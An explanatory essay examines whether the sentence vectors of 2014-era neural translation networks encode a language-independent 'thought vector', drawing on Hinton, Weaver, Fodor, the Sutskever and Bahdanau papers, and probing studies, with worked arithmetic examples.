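# Do translation networks' sentence vectors reveal a language-independent space of thought?

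## Sentence vectors, translation and the idea of a thought vector

In 2014, researchers at Google and in Montreal built a new kind of translation system from two neural networks. One network converted an English sentence into a list of numbers, and the other produced a French sentence from that list alone. The list is called a sentence vector, and its length is the same however long the sentence is. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called it a "thought vector" and described it as independent of language, so that an English sentence and its French translation would lead to the same thought. The idea also matters outside translation, because anyone trying to find out what a neural network is doing has to interpret similar lists of numbers.

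### How a list of numbers can stand for a sentence

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (1, 2, 2). Three numbers can give the position of a point in a room, or describe an arrow from a corner of the room to that point. The vectors inside a translation network have hundreds or thousands of entries, too many to picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The results from a group of units at one moment form a vector. To set the weights during training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, works backward through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error (backpropagation), and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.

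Such a network usually receives each word as a list of numbers, with a 1 in the place reserved for that word and 0 everywhere else, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe in a review for *Nature*. These lists make "Tuesday" no more similar to "Wednesday" than to "Norway". The network converts each list into a second, learned vector, which it uses to predict the next word. Words that appear in similar contexts acquire similar vectors, so "Tuesday" ends up close to "Wednesday" and "Sweden" close to "Norway", even though no one labels these words as weekdays or countries.

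"Close" needs a measure. The usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2). Then a · b = 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, both vectors have length 3, and the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of 27 degrees. The vector c = (2, −2, 1) also has length 3, but a · c = 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so a and c are at right angles and count as unrelated. Stretching a vector doesn't change its cosine with other vectors, so (10, 20, 20) has a cosine of 1 with a. A single cosine means little, since in some networks all the vectors point in roughly the same direction and any two sentences score high. Comparing cosines is more informative, because it shows whether a sentence's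 vector lies closer to that of its paraphrase or translation than to those of other sentences.

The encoder turns the words of a sentence into a single vector. Hinton described how the new translators work in November 2014, when he answered questions from the public on Reddit. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) reported the session the next month, and the blog post *Hinton's AMA is must read* (2015) reprints his description. The encoder is a recurrent network. It reads one word at a time and updates a state vector after each, so its final state, the sentence vector, depends on the entire sentence. The decoder, a second recurrent network, starts from this vector and assigns every French word a probability of coming first. The program picks a word, feeds it back into the decoder to get probabilities for the second word, and continues until it picks a full stop.

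The probability of a whole French sentence is the product of the probabilities of the picks. Three picks at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make 0.18. With v for the sentence vector and y1, y2 and so on for the French words, the logarithm of that product is a sum:

log P(y | v) = log P(y1 | v) + log P(y2 | v, y1) + …

Training raises this sum for translations that humans have written, and backpropagation carries the correction through the decoder into the encoder. The design is a bottleneck because all the decoder's information about the English sentence has to pass through v. The formula has no term for meaning. The encoder learns to produce whatever numbers help this decoder find the right French words, so if those numbers capture what the sentence means, they do so because that helped the decoder translate it.

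Researchers judged the output using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. The standard version calculates the share of matching sequences at lengths of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the output is too short. For example, if the reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Friday" and the machine wrote "the committee passed the new budget on Friday", seven of eight single words match, as do five of seven pairs, three of six triples and two of five quadruples, for a score of 59. The translation loses 41 points even though it is correct, and "the committee rejected the new budget on Friday", which reverses the meaning, also scores 59.

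Over thousands of sentences such accidents partly even out, and real systems score much lower than 59. In the conference tutorial *Deep Learning*, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun (2015) showed the results of a contest in translating TED talks from English to German, where the best entry scored 30.85 and the baseline 20.08. A gap that size shows that one system translates better than another, but it is poor evidence about what any particular vector contains.

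### Weaver's basement and the interlingua

People hoped to translate through a language-independent code long before these networks existed. Warren Weaver's memorandum *Translation* (1949) begins with a wartime story in which a mathematician enciphered a Turkish message of about a hundred words as columns of numbers. By the next day a colleague had recovered the message without knowing Turkish or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver guessed that the method relied on the frequencies and patterns of letters, and that languages must therefore share some statistical properties.

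Two years earlier he had written to the mathematician Norbert Wiener that a Russian article looked to him like English written in strange symbols that needed decoding. Wiener thought a mechanical scheme had little chance of working because the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague and their connotations too extensive.

In his most general proposal, Weaver imagined people living in tall closed towers on a common foundation. They shout to one another with little success until somebody goes down and finds a great open basement where all of them can talk. To translate from Chinese to Arabic, perhaps one should descend to "the real but as yet undiscovered universal language" and come up again in the other tower. Weaver treated decipherment as a special case of this, but a code-breaker could go straight from Russian to English even if no universal language existed. The translation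 networks of 2014 may likewise have worked without one.

The engineers who followed Weaver wrote their rules by hand. In *Methods of Linguistic Analysis in Machine Translation*, John Hutchins (1984) sorted their systems into three strategies. A direct system is built for one pair of languages and translates by looking up the words and rearranging them. A transfer system analyses the source sentence into an abstract structure that still belongs to the source language, converts this into a corresponding structure of the target language, and generates the output from that. An interlingua system analyses the sentence into a representation of its meaning that belongs to no particular language, from which it can generate a translation into any target language. Nearly all systems before the late 1960s were direct. In *The Evolution of Machine Translation Systems*, Hutchins (1982) places the development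 of the other two strategies between 1966 and 1975.

An interlingua was appealing partly because translating among many languages would take fewer programs. Direct translation among n languages takes n(n − 1) programs, one for each ordered pair, while an interlingua takes 2n, one into it and one out of it for each language. For ten languages, that is 90 programs against 20. But somebody had to design the interlingua. A group in Grenoble worked on the approach from 1962 to 1971. According to Ghita (2022), its system never managed to reduce texts to representations of meaning, and it destroyed much of the surface information that would have helped to produce the target text. Part of the problem was inherent in the approach, because an interlingua has to discard what is peculiar to the source language, and a good translation sometimes depends on those details.

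### Hinton's thesis

In effect, Hinton proposed to let a network find the interlingua that people had failed to write. The fullest statement of this proposal is in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides whose timeline runs to 2017. Hinton called translation a perfect problem for symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply rules to strings of symbols, because translation has symbols at both ends and linguists already know many of the rules. He contrasted this with an "utterly crazy" alternative, in which a network learns to convert the input sentence into a big pattern of neural activity that is language independent. "This pattern is a thought vector", he wrote, and the network then learns to convert it into a sentence in the target language.

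On the next slide, Hinton described a thought as a big pattern of activity, "not anything like a symbolic expression". He said people refer to a thought by a string of symbols that would cause it or that it would cause, much as one might refer to a pain by naming the injury. He added that sentences "are not even the shadows of thoughts" and that the way people refer to a thought has little in common with the thought itself.

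He had been more careful on Reddit, where he predicted language independence only for future systems with one encoder and one decoder per language, trained so that every pairing worked. He had a good reason to expect it. If a Dutch sentence is translated into 25 other languages, training adjusts the Dutch encoder using corrections from all 25 decoders, which he compared to stereo sound from 25 directions. A vector used to produce Turkish and Polish as well as French can't be tailored to French alone. And because the French decoder has to work with vectors from the Dutch, Turkish and Polish encoders, training pushes those encoders towards a code it can use. But this pressure doesn't guarantee language independence. With enough room in the vector, an encoder could include separate information for different decoders, and a decoder could learn several codes.

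In May 2015 Hinton told The Guardian, "I think you can capture a thought by a vector," and predicted that machines built along these lines would have common sense within a decade (*Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence*, 2015). By 2025 fluent conversation with computers was ordinary, though the programs that provided it did not encode each sentence as a single vector. The newspaper's paraphrase of Hinton is hard to reconcile with the slides. It describes the thought as a bridge that a program can transfer into "the French version of the meaning space", which implies that there is also an English version. Two spaces with a mapping between them are closer to the transfer strategy than to an interlingua.

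In the *Nature* review, published the same month, LeCun and colleagues wrote that an English encoder can learn to make its final state "a good representation of the thought expressed by the sentence". They thought the speed with which this naive method had become competitive with the best existing systems raised serious doubts about whether understanding a sentence requires internal symbolic expressions and rules of inference. They found it more compatible with the view that everyday reasoning consists of many simultaneous analogies, each of which lends some plausibility to a conclusion. They ended by calling for operations on large vectors to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols. *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a critical essay in Noema, called the article a manifesto and its ending an attack on symbols.

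The review offers less evidence for a language-independent thought than its wording suggests. It includes a map of how an English-to-French network represents phrases, in which similar phrases such as "over the past few months", "in the last few days" and "the last two decades" are near one another. But all the phrases are English, and those near one another share much of their wording, so the map doesn't show whether the network groups them by meaning or by form. Hinton and colleagues nevertheless called the encoder's output a "universal representation" in their tutorial at the end of 2015.

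In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), the same three researchers, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, argued that people reason primarily by intuitive analogy, using vectors, and that step-by-step logical reasoning came much later. They added that deep learning for tasks requiring a deliberate sequence of steps was still at an early stage. It has since moved past that stage, but language models do much of their deliberate reasoning by writing out the steps in words, so their success does not establish what the vectors can do alone.

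In more recent statements, Hinton still opposes symbolic accounts of reasoning, but on different grounds. In an interview with the University of Edinburgh, Galanos and Hinton (2024), he gave an example of reasoning that logic cannot supply. He asked whether it is more plausible that all cats are male and all dogs are female, or the reverse. Many people, and in his experience especially men, find it obvious that the cats are female. He explained this by similarity, because in their culture the large feature vector for "cat" is more like the one for "woman" than the one for "man". He also pointed out that transformers, the networks behind current language models, compare pairs of vectors as a basic operation.

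The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* summarises a June 2025 lecture in which Hinton described a tiny language model from 1985. The model learned to turn word symbols into patterns of features and to predict the next word from interactions between those features. Hinton regards today's large models as its descendants and as "by far the best model we have of how people understand language". He gave the same account in Hobart in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). This version of his argument relies on interactions among many word vectors. It no longer needs a single sentence vector, translation or independence from any language.

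### Fodor's language of thought

The classic statement of the view Hinton was attacking is *The Language of Thought* (1975), by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that people think in an inner code with its own vocabulary and grammar, distinct from English or any other spoken language. In his view, the thought that Mary loves John has parts that stand for Mary, loving and John, and their arrangement determines who loves whom.

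His case rests on patterns in what people can do. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary, as one would expect if both thoughts consist of the same parts. People can think endlessly many new thoughts, which a finite stock of parts and rules for combining them would explain. From "it is raining and it is cold" a person can conclude that it is raining. The same inference works whatever the two halves are about, and a mechanism could make it by detaching one part from the whole. In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used these points to argue against neural networks. They granted that a pattern of activity can represent something, but objected that nothing in the format makes one portion of the pattern the part for Mary. They concluded that nothing guarantees that a network able to represent one of the two thoughts about Mary and John can represent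 the other, or that its inferences depend on structure.

A working translator understandably looked like an answer. To translate "Mary loves John" into French, a system has to keep track of who loves whom, and do the same for sentences nobody has written before. The network managed this often enough to compete with established systems, using symbols only at its input and output and vectors in between.

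Fodor's defenders can reply, however, that if the decoder can recover subject, verb and object from the vector, then the vector contains information about the parts, even if not in an obvious form. The network may then be one way of building a language of thought, just as a computer's voltages are one way of building a program. To decide the matter, we would need to know whether the network's own operations use that structure, which a BLEU score doesn't measure. It is also unclear how much understanding translation takes, since a bilingual clerk can translate a legal contract correctly without being able to say what follows from it.

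Fodor and Hinton agree that the inner code of thought is not a spoken language. If speakers of French and of Turkish both think in Fodor's code, then it is the common basement that Weaver imagined beneath all languages. Finding that a network uses one code for all languages would therefore fit Fodor's view as well as it fits Hinton's. They disagree about what the code is made of and how thinking operates on it.

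### What would count for and against a thought vector

"Language-independent thought vector" packs together separate claims, and the evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The content claim is that the vector encodes the sentence's meaning. It gains support if a decoder can recover who did what to whom, when, and whether it happened at all, and is weakened if sentences with different meanings get vectors that no decoder can tell apart. A decoder is also a model of the target language, so given a vector that encodes a dog, a man and biting but not who bit whom, it will write "the dog bit the man" and usually be right. The test therefore has to use unlikely sentences such as "the man bit the dog", which the decoder would probably get wrong if the vector didn't encode the roles.

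The shared-code claim is that translations of one sentence get nearly the same vector. Evidence for it would be an English sentence whose vector is closer to that of its Turkish translation than to those of other English sentences, especially ones that differ from it by one crucial word. A decoder that works on vectors from a language it was not trained on would also support the claim. Vectors that cluster by language regardless of meaning would count against it. A translator with only an English encoder and a French decoder cannot provide evidence either way, because it never encodes a French sentence. The claim became testable only with systems trained on many languages.

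The thought claim is that a system can reason with a sentence's vector as well as restate the sentence. The unsigned text *Connectionist AI* makes the strongest version of this claim, that thoughts are the hidden states of a recurrent network and reasoning is just a sequence of such states. A system would support the claim if it computed a new vector from the vectors of some premises and decoded it into a conclusion that follows from them. The conclusion should also change in the right way when an experimenter alters a premise inside the vector. It would count against the claim if a system could paraphrase and translate from the vector but had to go back to the words to draw any inference. Hinton's favourite illustration is that the vector for Paris minus France plus Italy comes out near Rome. This is a small success of the required kind, since arithmetic on vectors yields a right answer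 without a stated rule, but it involves only single words and one simple relation.

None of these claims follows from another. Suppose the French encoder uses the English code with a fixed rotation applied to all of it, so that an English sentence gets the vector (1, 2, 2) and its French translation gets (2, −2, 1). A decoder trained on the French code can recover all the content, yet the cosine between the two vectors is 0. Conversely, an encoder that gives every sentence in every language the same vector makes translations agree completely but records no content. An encoder that records only the topic would place "it rained" next to its Turkish translation, but equally close to "it did not rain".

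A representation can carry a sentence's content in a code shared across languages without being a thought. In the International Code of Signals, which ships use, the flags N and C together mean that a vessel is in distress and needs immediate help, whatever language the crew speaks. But a sailor has to read the flags before working out what to do next, because nobody can do that reasoning by operating on the flags themselves. Reasoning also doesn't require a shared code or a full record of the sentence. Someone who speaks only Turkish, and perhaps thinks in Turkish, can still reason. So can someone who has forgotten most of a letter and remembers only that the meeting is off.

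## The 2014 English-to-French translator

The most influential of the systems behind Hinton's idea came from Google. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) described a translator with a strict bottleneck and gave a reason to think that its vectors capture meaning. A translation is roughly a paraphrase, so training a network to translate should lead it to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. They supported this with a BLEU score and a small plot.

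### From an English sentence to 8,000 numbers

The encoder, a recurrent network, applies the same weights at every word. In the simplest version, with x_t for the vector of word number t and h_t for the state after that word,

h_t = σ(W x_t + U h_{t−1})

W and U are tables of learned weights, and σ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1. By the end of "Mary loves John", the state keeps only the information about "Mary" that the later updates have preserved. In a thirty-word sentence, very little information about the first word may remain, and Sutskever and his co-authors could not get a plain network of this kind to learn the task.

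They used a variant called long short-term memory, or LSTM, which dates from 1997. Its units have gates that control how much of an old value survives each step. A simpler gated unit, which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced in Montreal the same year, makes the principle easier to see:

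new value = z × old value + (1 − z) × candidate

The candidate is the value a plain unit would have stored. The unit recomputes the gate z, a number between 0 and 1, at every word. If z stays at 0.9, 35 percent of a value is left after ten words and 4 percent after thirty. At 0.99, the figures are 90 and 74 percent. Training sets the weights that determine the gates, so some units can come to hold a value for a whole sentence while others change at every word.

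The Google encoder had four layers of 1,000 LSTM units, and each unit stored two numbers, a memory and an output. The sentence vector v is the encoder's state after the last word, so it consists of 4 × 1,000 × 2 = 8,000 numbers.

The decoder, another four-layer LSTM with its own weights, takes v as its starting state. The probability of a French sentence y, given an English sentence x, is again the product of the probabilities of its words:

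p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | v, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Each factor comes from a list of probabilities for 80,000 French words. The encoder's vocabulary had 160,000 English words. A single marker replaced any word outside these vocabularies, so the French translation gave the name of Audi board member Ulrich Hackenberg as "Ulrich" followed by the marker.

The translator used beam search to look for the most probable French sentence, since no program can try them all. It kept a handful of partial translations, extended each with every possible next word and discarded all but the best few. The network had 384 million weights. Training took about ten days on eight graphics processors and used 12 million sentence pairs, containing 304 million English words and 348 million French words.

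### Reading the sentence backwards

The system worked much better when the encoder read the English from last word to first, while the French stayed in its normal order. This change alone raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6 and cut perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network was choosing between at each step, from 5.8 to 4.7.

The authors offered a plausible but incomplete explanation. When a three-word English sentence a b c is followed by its French translation α β γ, each French word comes three places after its English counterpart. If the English is reversed to c b a, the distances become 1, 3 and 5. The average is still 3, but a and α are now next to each other. Backpropagation can establish that connection early in training and build on it.

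The explanation depends on English and French having similar word order, and it describes a network that learns by linking words to words. This is weak evidence against the idea that v holds a thought independent of its wording. The trick may have helped training find good weights, and we may learn little from that about the code those weights produced.

### The record score came from five vectors

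The translator's main result was a BLEU score of 34.81, compared with 33.30 for a phrase-based system on the same test. Phrase-based systems, the standard technology of the time, cut a sentence into short phrases, look up translations of them and use statistics about French to choose and arrange the pieces. According to Sutskever and colleagues, this was the first time a purely neural translator had beaten such a system on a large task, even though theirs lost points on every word outside its vocabulary.

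The score of 34.81 came from an ensemble of five networks, which differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training sentences. Each network encoded the English sentence, and the program combined their predictions for each French word. A single network scored 30.59, below the phrase-based system. The record translator therefore had five vectors of 8,000 numbers for each sentence. Nothing in training made entry 17 of one vector correspond to entry 17 of another, and each decoder used only its own encoder's vector. If the vector is the thought that the sentence expresses, it is strange that five networks trained on the same examples should each have their own version of it.

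The authors also had the networks re-rank a thousand candidate translations per sentence from the phrase-based system, which raised that system's score to 36.5. This result is weaker evidence about v. In the reviews published online by NeurIPS, the conference where the work appeared, one reviewer asked whether a network that never saw the English would have helped as much, simply by preferring good French. The authors agreed that the comparison was necessary, but their published results don't include it.

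The same exchange shows how quickly scores were improving. The networks in the first submitted version scored 16.2 in direct translation, but an error had left them with less than a quarter of the training data. After fixing the error, doubling the vocabulary and changing the training procedure, the authors reported 30.77 for an ensemble of six networks. Any conclusion drawn from the first version about what sentence vectors cannot do would have been out of date within months.

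A system with a decent score can still badly garble a message. *Machine Translation with RNN* (Guerzhoy, 2017), a set of teaching slides based on Sutskever's own, gives an example in the opposite direction, French to English. A committee had recommended that pilots be allowed to ask passengers to switch off their devices during instrument landings in poor visibility. In the network's version, pilots could ask passengers "to stop their aircraft from landing in instruments under low visibility conditions". The French word *appareil* can mean a device or an aircraft, which explains part of the mistake. The translation kept the committee, pilots, passengers, landing and poor visibility, but it lost the part that matters most for the content claim, namely who should do what to which machine.

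### Long sentences

One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought a practical translator had to scale to long sentences and wrote, "I think it's clear that your method cannot." Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) had given good reason for this doubt in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*. They tested a similar bottleneck system and found that its quality fell rapidly as sentences grew longer. It scored 13.92 overall, against 33.30 for the phrase-based system. On sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words, the gap was much smaller, at 27.03 against 35.40.

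One of their samples shows how the translation failed. The English sentence is a question about how a state can guarantee "adequate access" to licensed marijuana while keeping the shops at least 1,000 feet from schools, parks and other places where children gather. The French output is about the balance of children's rights within the limits of a blood-collection business. The decoder, which is also a model of French, evidently received some idea of balance, children, limits and a business, and made a grammatical sentence from it.

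Cho and colleagues thought the most likely cause was that a fixed-length vector can't hold enough information for a long, complicated sentence, so the network drops some topics to keep others. When they swapped their encoder for a different one, which merges neighbouring words step by step into something like a grammatical tree, the trouble with long sentences remained. Both versions used the same kind of decoder, so they thought the decoder might also be at fault.

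The Google team's BLEU scores, by contrast, did not fall at all for sentences under 35 words and fell only slightly for the longest. Their vector had 8,000 numbers, compared with 1,000 in Montreal, and their networks had four layers. They had also not limited training to sentences of at most 30 words, as Cho's group had in its main experiments (a limit of 50 gave a similar trend). Any of these differences could have helped. But networks that read the English backwards did much better on long sentences than otherwise identical networks that read it forwards. Both kinds had the same 8,000 numbers to fill, so the forward readers did worse because they had learned to use the vector badly, not because it was too small.

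How much a vector of a given size can store is a separate question, studied in separate experiments. In Montreal, Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) avoided overloading the vector. In *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation*, they cut long sentences into clauses that the network could translate with confidence. This improved the results, but it also meant that a long sentence no longer had a single vector.

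### Six sentences about a card

A picture in the Google paper is the evidence that most resembles a look at a thought. It shows the encoder's vectors for a few English phrases as points on a flat page. *Word and Sentence Representations*, a university lecture (Bojar, 2019), reproduces one set of six. "I gave her a card in the garden" landed near a variant with the garden moved to the front and near the passive version, "She was given a card by me in the garden". A separate group contained "She gave me a card in the garden", its variant with the garden first, and its passive, "I was given a card by her in the garden".

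The groups follow who gave the card to whom, and shared words alone do not explain them. "She was given a card by me in the garden" shares "she" and "me" with "She gave me a card in the garden", so a system that only counted words would tend to put those two together. The encoder instead placed the passive sentence with the active one that describes the same event. For these six sentences, then, its vectors reflect roles, as the content claim requires.

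Six sentences is a small sample, and a reviewer remarked that the examples "could be cherry-picked". The plotting method also makes the examples look more convincing. Principal component analysis projects the points onto the plane where they are most spread out. Six points can differ along up to five independent directions, but the plot shows only two. The sentences were chosen to differ mainly in who the giver is, so it is not very surprising that the plot separates them by giver. The plot doesn't show whether "I gave her a cart in the garden" would have landed on top of the first group.

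French grammar raises a further problem. English can make the recipient the subject of a passive verb, as in "she was given a card", but French can't do this with *donner* ("give"). The natural translation of "She was given a card by me" is *je lui ai donné une carte*, which also translates "I gave her a card". Giving both English sentences nearly the same vector would therefore be useful for an encoder trained to serve a French decoder, whether or not the vector represented a thought. The picture's most impressive feature may thus be a result of French grammar.

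All the phrases are English, as they were on the map in the *Nature* review. The system had no French encoder, so the picture can't show whether a French sentence about a card in a garden would appear near these six.

### Why one pair of languages gives no reason for a neutral code

Successful translation is not enough to show that v represents meaning independently of language. If the decoder can write correct French from v alone, then arguably v must contain the meaning that the English and the French share. But v could contain that meaning in the same way the English sentence does, by being a code for that sentence.

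Suppose a language has only four sentences, and human translators have translated them into French. One encoder gives sentences with the same meaning the same number, while another numbers the sentences in alphabetical order.

| English | Code by meaning | Code by alphabet | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| it rained | 1 | 1 | il a plu |
| it snowed | 2 | 2 | il a neigé |
| rain fell | 1 | 3 | il a plu |
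| snow fell | 2 | 4 | il a neigé |

A decoder for the first code learns that 1 goes with *il a plu* and 2 with *il a neigé*. A decoder for the second, alphabetical code learns that 1 and 3 go with *il a plu*, and 2 and 4 with *il a neigé*. Both decoders give the right French a probability of 1, so the training score, the logarithm of that probability, is 0 in each case and can't be improved. Yet the alphabetical code puts "it rained" closer to "it snowed" than to "rain fell", and we wouldn't call its number 3 the thought that rain fell.

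For any encoder that gives every English sentence a different vector, a strong enough decoder can recover the English and translate it exactly as well as if it had received the text itself. Since the training formula contains only p(y | v), it does not favor a code for meanings over a code for English words.

A defender of thought vectors can object to the phrase "strong enough", because real decoders are limited. A look-up table for 12 million sentences is useless for a new one, so training has to favour codes from which a modest decoder can work out the French for sentences outside the training data. Such codes will tend to put sentences with similar translations close together. This is a fair reply, and that tendency probably explains why the card sentences fell into sensible groups.

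Training a network to translate English into French yields a code that suits French. "His book is old" and "Her book is old" both become *son livre est vieux*, because *son* agrees with the book, not its owner. An encoder trained only to translate into French could therefore give both sentences the same vector without lowering its score. A German decoder would then lack the information needed to choose between *sein Buch* and *ihr Buch*. With one pair of languages, the vector may be anything from a re-encoding of the English sentence to a plan for the French one, depending on how much of the translation each network does. A language-neutral meaning lies somewhere in that range, but nothing in the training favors it over the alternatives.

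Later experiments suggest that the encoder can contribute surprisingly little to translation. In *Echo State Neural Machine Translation*, Garg, Cao and Ge (2020) gave the recurrent layers of an English-to-French encoder random weights and never trained them. With the rest of the system trained as usual, it scored 35.21 BLEU, about nine tenths of the 39.15 it reached when everything was trained. This test is less demanding than a single-vector bottleneck, because the system learned its word vectors and the decoder could look back at every encoder state. Freezing nearly everything, including the word vectors, cut the score to 4.44. Still, the result shows that a decoder can adapt to an encoder whose recurrent weights were never trained.

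For today's language models, a theorem supports the recoding view. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard conditions, a transformer language model almost never produces the same vector at the last position for two different input texts. The squared distance between the two vectors is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights gives the two texts different vectors. Random starting weights fall outside the zero set with probability one, and ordinary training steps don't move the model into it. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, none of which found two texts with the same vector.

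In principle, then, the last vector in such a model identifies the exact wording of the input, including every comma and spelling mistake. But the method that Nikolaou and colleagues offer for recovering the text needs the vectors at all positions, and it tries out words one position at a time until each vector matches. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats the inversion as a problem with one correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently. The theorem also allows two paraphrases to have vectors that are extremely close without being equal, so it doesn't refute the shared-code claim. It does mean that we can't infer that a vector represents a sentence's meaning just because it contains everything the sentence says, since the sentence's exact wording contains all of that too.

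### Attention removes the single vector

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, in Montreal, removed the bottleneck while the Google team was making it work. Their paper, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), describes a translator that keeps the encoder's state at every word and lets the decoder use all of these states. They called this mechanism attention.

Their encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards. Joining their states at word j gives a vector h_j of 2,000 numbers, which reflects the whole sentence but mostly the words around j. Before writing French word number i, the decoder is in some state s_{i−1}. A small network a, trained together with the rest, scores how relevant each English position is at that moment:

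e_ij = a(s_{i−1}, h_j)

The system turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and mixes the encoder states in those proportions:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

The result, c_i, is the context vector for that one French word. Suppose the English is "European Economic Area" and the decoder is about to write *zone*, the French for "area". If the scores for the three English words are 0, 1 and 3, their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to 23.81, so the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. If the three states were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), the context vector would be about (1.73, 1.80), close to the state for "Area". The weights shift for the next French word because the decoder is in a new state. In the trained system, they jumped ahead to "Area" for *zone* and then stepped back through "Economic" and "European", although the training data didn't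 mark which words correspond.

To measure what attention added, the paper compares a bottleneck system and an attention system trained on the same data, with sentences of up to 50 words. The attention system scored 26.75 BLEU and the bottleneck system 17.82. Even an attention system trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored higher than the bottleneck system, at 21.50. The attention system trained on the longer sentences showed no decline on sentences of 50 words or more. In one test sentence, a doctor may admit a patient "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The bottleneck system translated the beginning correctly but then based the decision on the patient's state of health, while the attention system kept the correct meaning.

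These were clear wins for attention in a fair comparison, but it did not outscore the Google system. All scores below are for the same English-to-French test.

| System | What the decoder receives | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | one vector of 1,000 numbers | 13.92 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, no attention | one vector of 1,000 numbers | 17.82 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, attention | a context vector for each French word | 26.75 |
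| The same, with longer training | a context vector for each French word | 28.45 |
| Sutskever and colleagues, one network | one vector of 8,000 numbers | 30.59 |
| Phrase-based system | phrases from the sentence | 33.30 |
| Sutskever and colleagues, five networks | five vectors of 8,000 numbers | 34.81 |

The Montreal networks were smaller and had vocabularies of only 30,000 words per language, which hurt their scores badly. On sentences made up entirely of words in those vocabularies, the attention system with longer training scored 36.15 and the phrase-based system 35.63. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) tested whether more depth would let the bottleneck design catch up with attention, comparing deep translators of both kinds. The deep bottleneck model beat the 2014 Google design at nearly all sentence lengths, but on long sentences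 it fell behind the attention model, which maintained its quality beyond 70 words.

With attention, the amount the decoder can draw on grows with the length of the sentence, from 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 numbers for 20 words to 100,000 for 50 words. Attention also needs a separate weight for every pair of an English and a French word. Two sentences of 30 words need 900 weights, which takes little computation at that length. In 2017 the transformer dropped recurrence and kept attention, and it became the basis of later translators.

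Most translation networks since then have not compressed a sentence into a single vector, although multilingual encoders have brought back this bottleneck at much higher quality. A context vector is no substitute, because the network computes a new one for each output word, using both the English and the French already written. Bojar compares it to a state of mind after reading and producing a certain amount of text. Averaging the encoder states gives a sentence vector, but the decoder never used that average, so a finding about it may reveal little about how the system translates.

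In *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* (2018), Cífka and Bojar modified translators with attention so that everything again had to pass through a single representation of fixed size. The best of these models translated almost as well as those without this restriction. They also tested the vectors on other tasks, including whether paraphrases ended up close together, and found that the better a model's BLEU score was, the worse its vectors represented meaning.

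## What classifiers find in translation vectors

The plot of sentences about a card in a garden covered six sentences and one distinction. Researchers can examine thousands of sentences at once by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of a sentence from its vector.

Take the tense of the main verb. An experimenter runs 100,000 sentences through an encoder that has finished training, saves the vectors, and records whether each sentence is in the past or the present. The encoder's weights no longer change. The simplest probe has one weight for each entry of the vector and computes

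p(past | v) = σ(w · v + b)

Training adjusts only the weights w and the number b. If v = (1, 2, 2), w = (0.5, −1, 1.5) and b = −0.5, the sum is 0.5 − 2 + 3 − 0.5 = 1. σ converts this to 0.73, so the probe classifies the sentence as past tense. The experimenter then counts how often the probe classifies new sentences correctly. A more powerful probe has a layer of units between the vector and the answer and can detect combinations of entries that a weighted sum misses.

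If a probe identifies tense correctly 90 percent of the time when guessing would be right half the time, the vectors contain information about tense, but the decoder doesn't necessarily use it. Finnish, for example, has a single pronoun, *hän*, for "he" and "she". An English-to-Finnish encoder may leave traces of the English pronoun in the vector, and a probe could find them, although the decoder writes *hän* either way. A probe for whether the subject is singular or plural might get the same score, but the decoder needs that information to choose a verb ending. To find out what the decoder uses, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the translation changes.

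A sentence's wording already contains everything a probe could find in its vector, so a probe's score is best read as a measure of how easy the encoder has made a property to extract.

### Ten tests of a sentence vector

The computer scientist Raymond Mooney once said, with some swearing, that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) borrowed the phrase for the title of *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, in which they designed ten tasks to measure what information about a sentence a vector does hold. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences taken from books.

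Some of the tasks concern the surface of the sentence, such as its length, and others concern its grammar. In the hardest tasks, the classifier must detect whether someone has altered the sentence. In one of these, half the sentences contain a noun or verb that doesn't belong, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where "spoonful" replaced the book's "ploy". In another, two clauses may have been swapped, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories".

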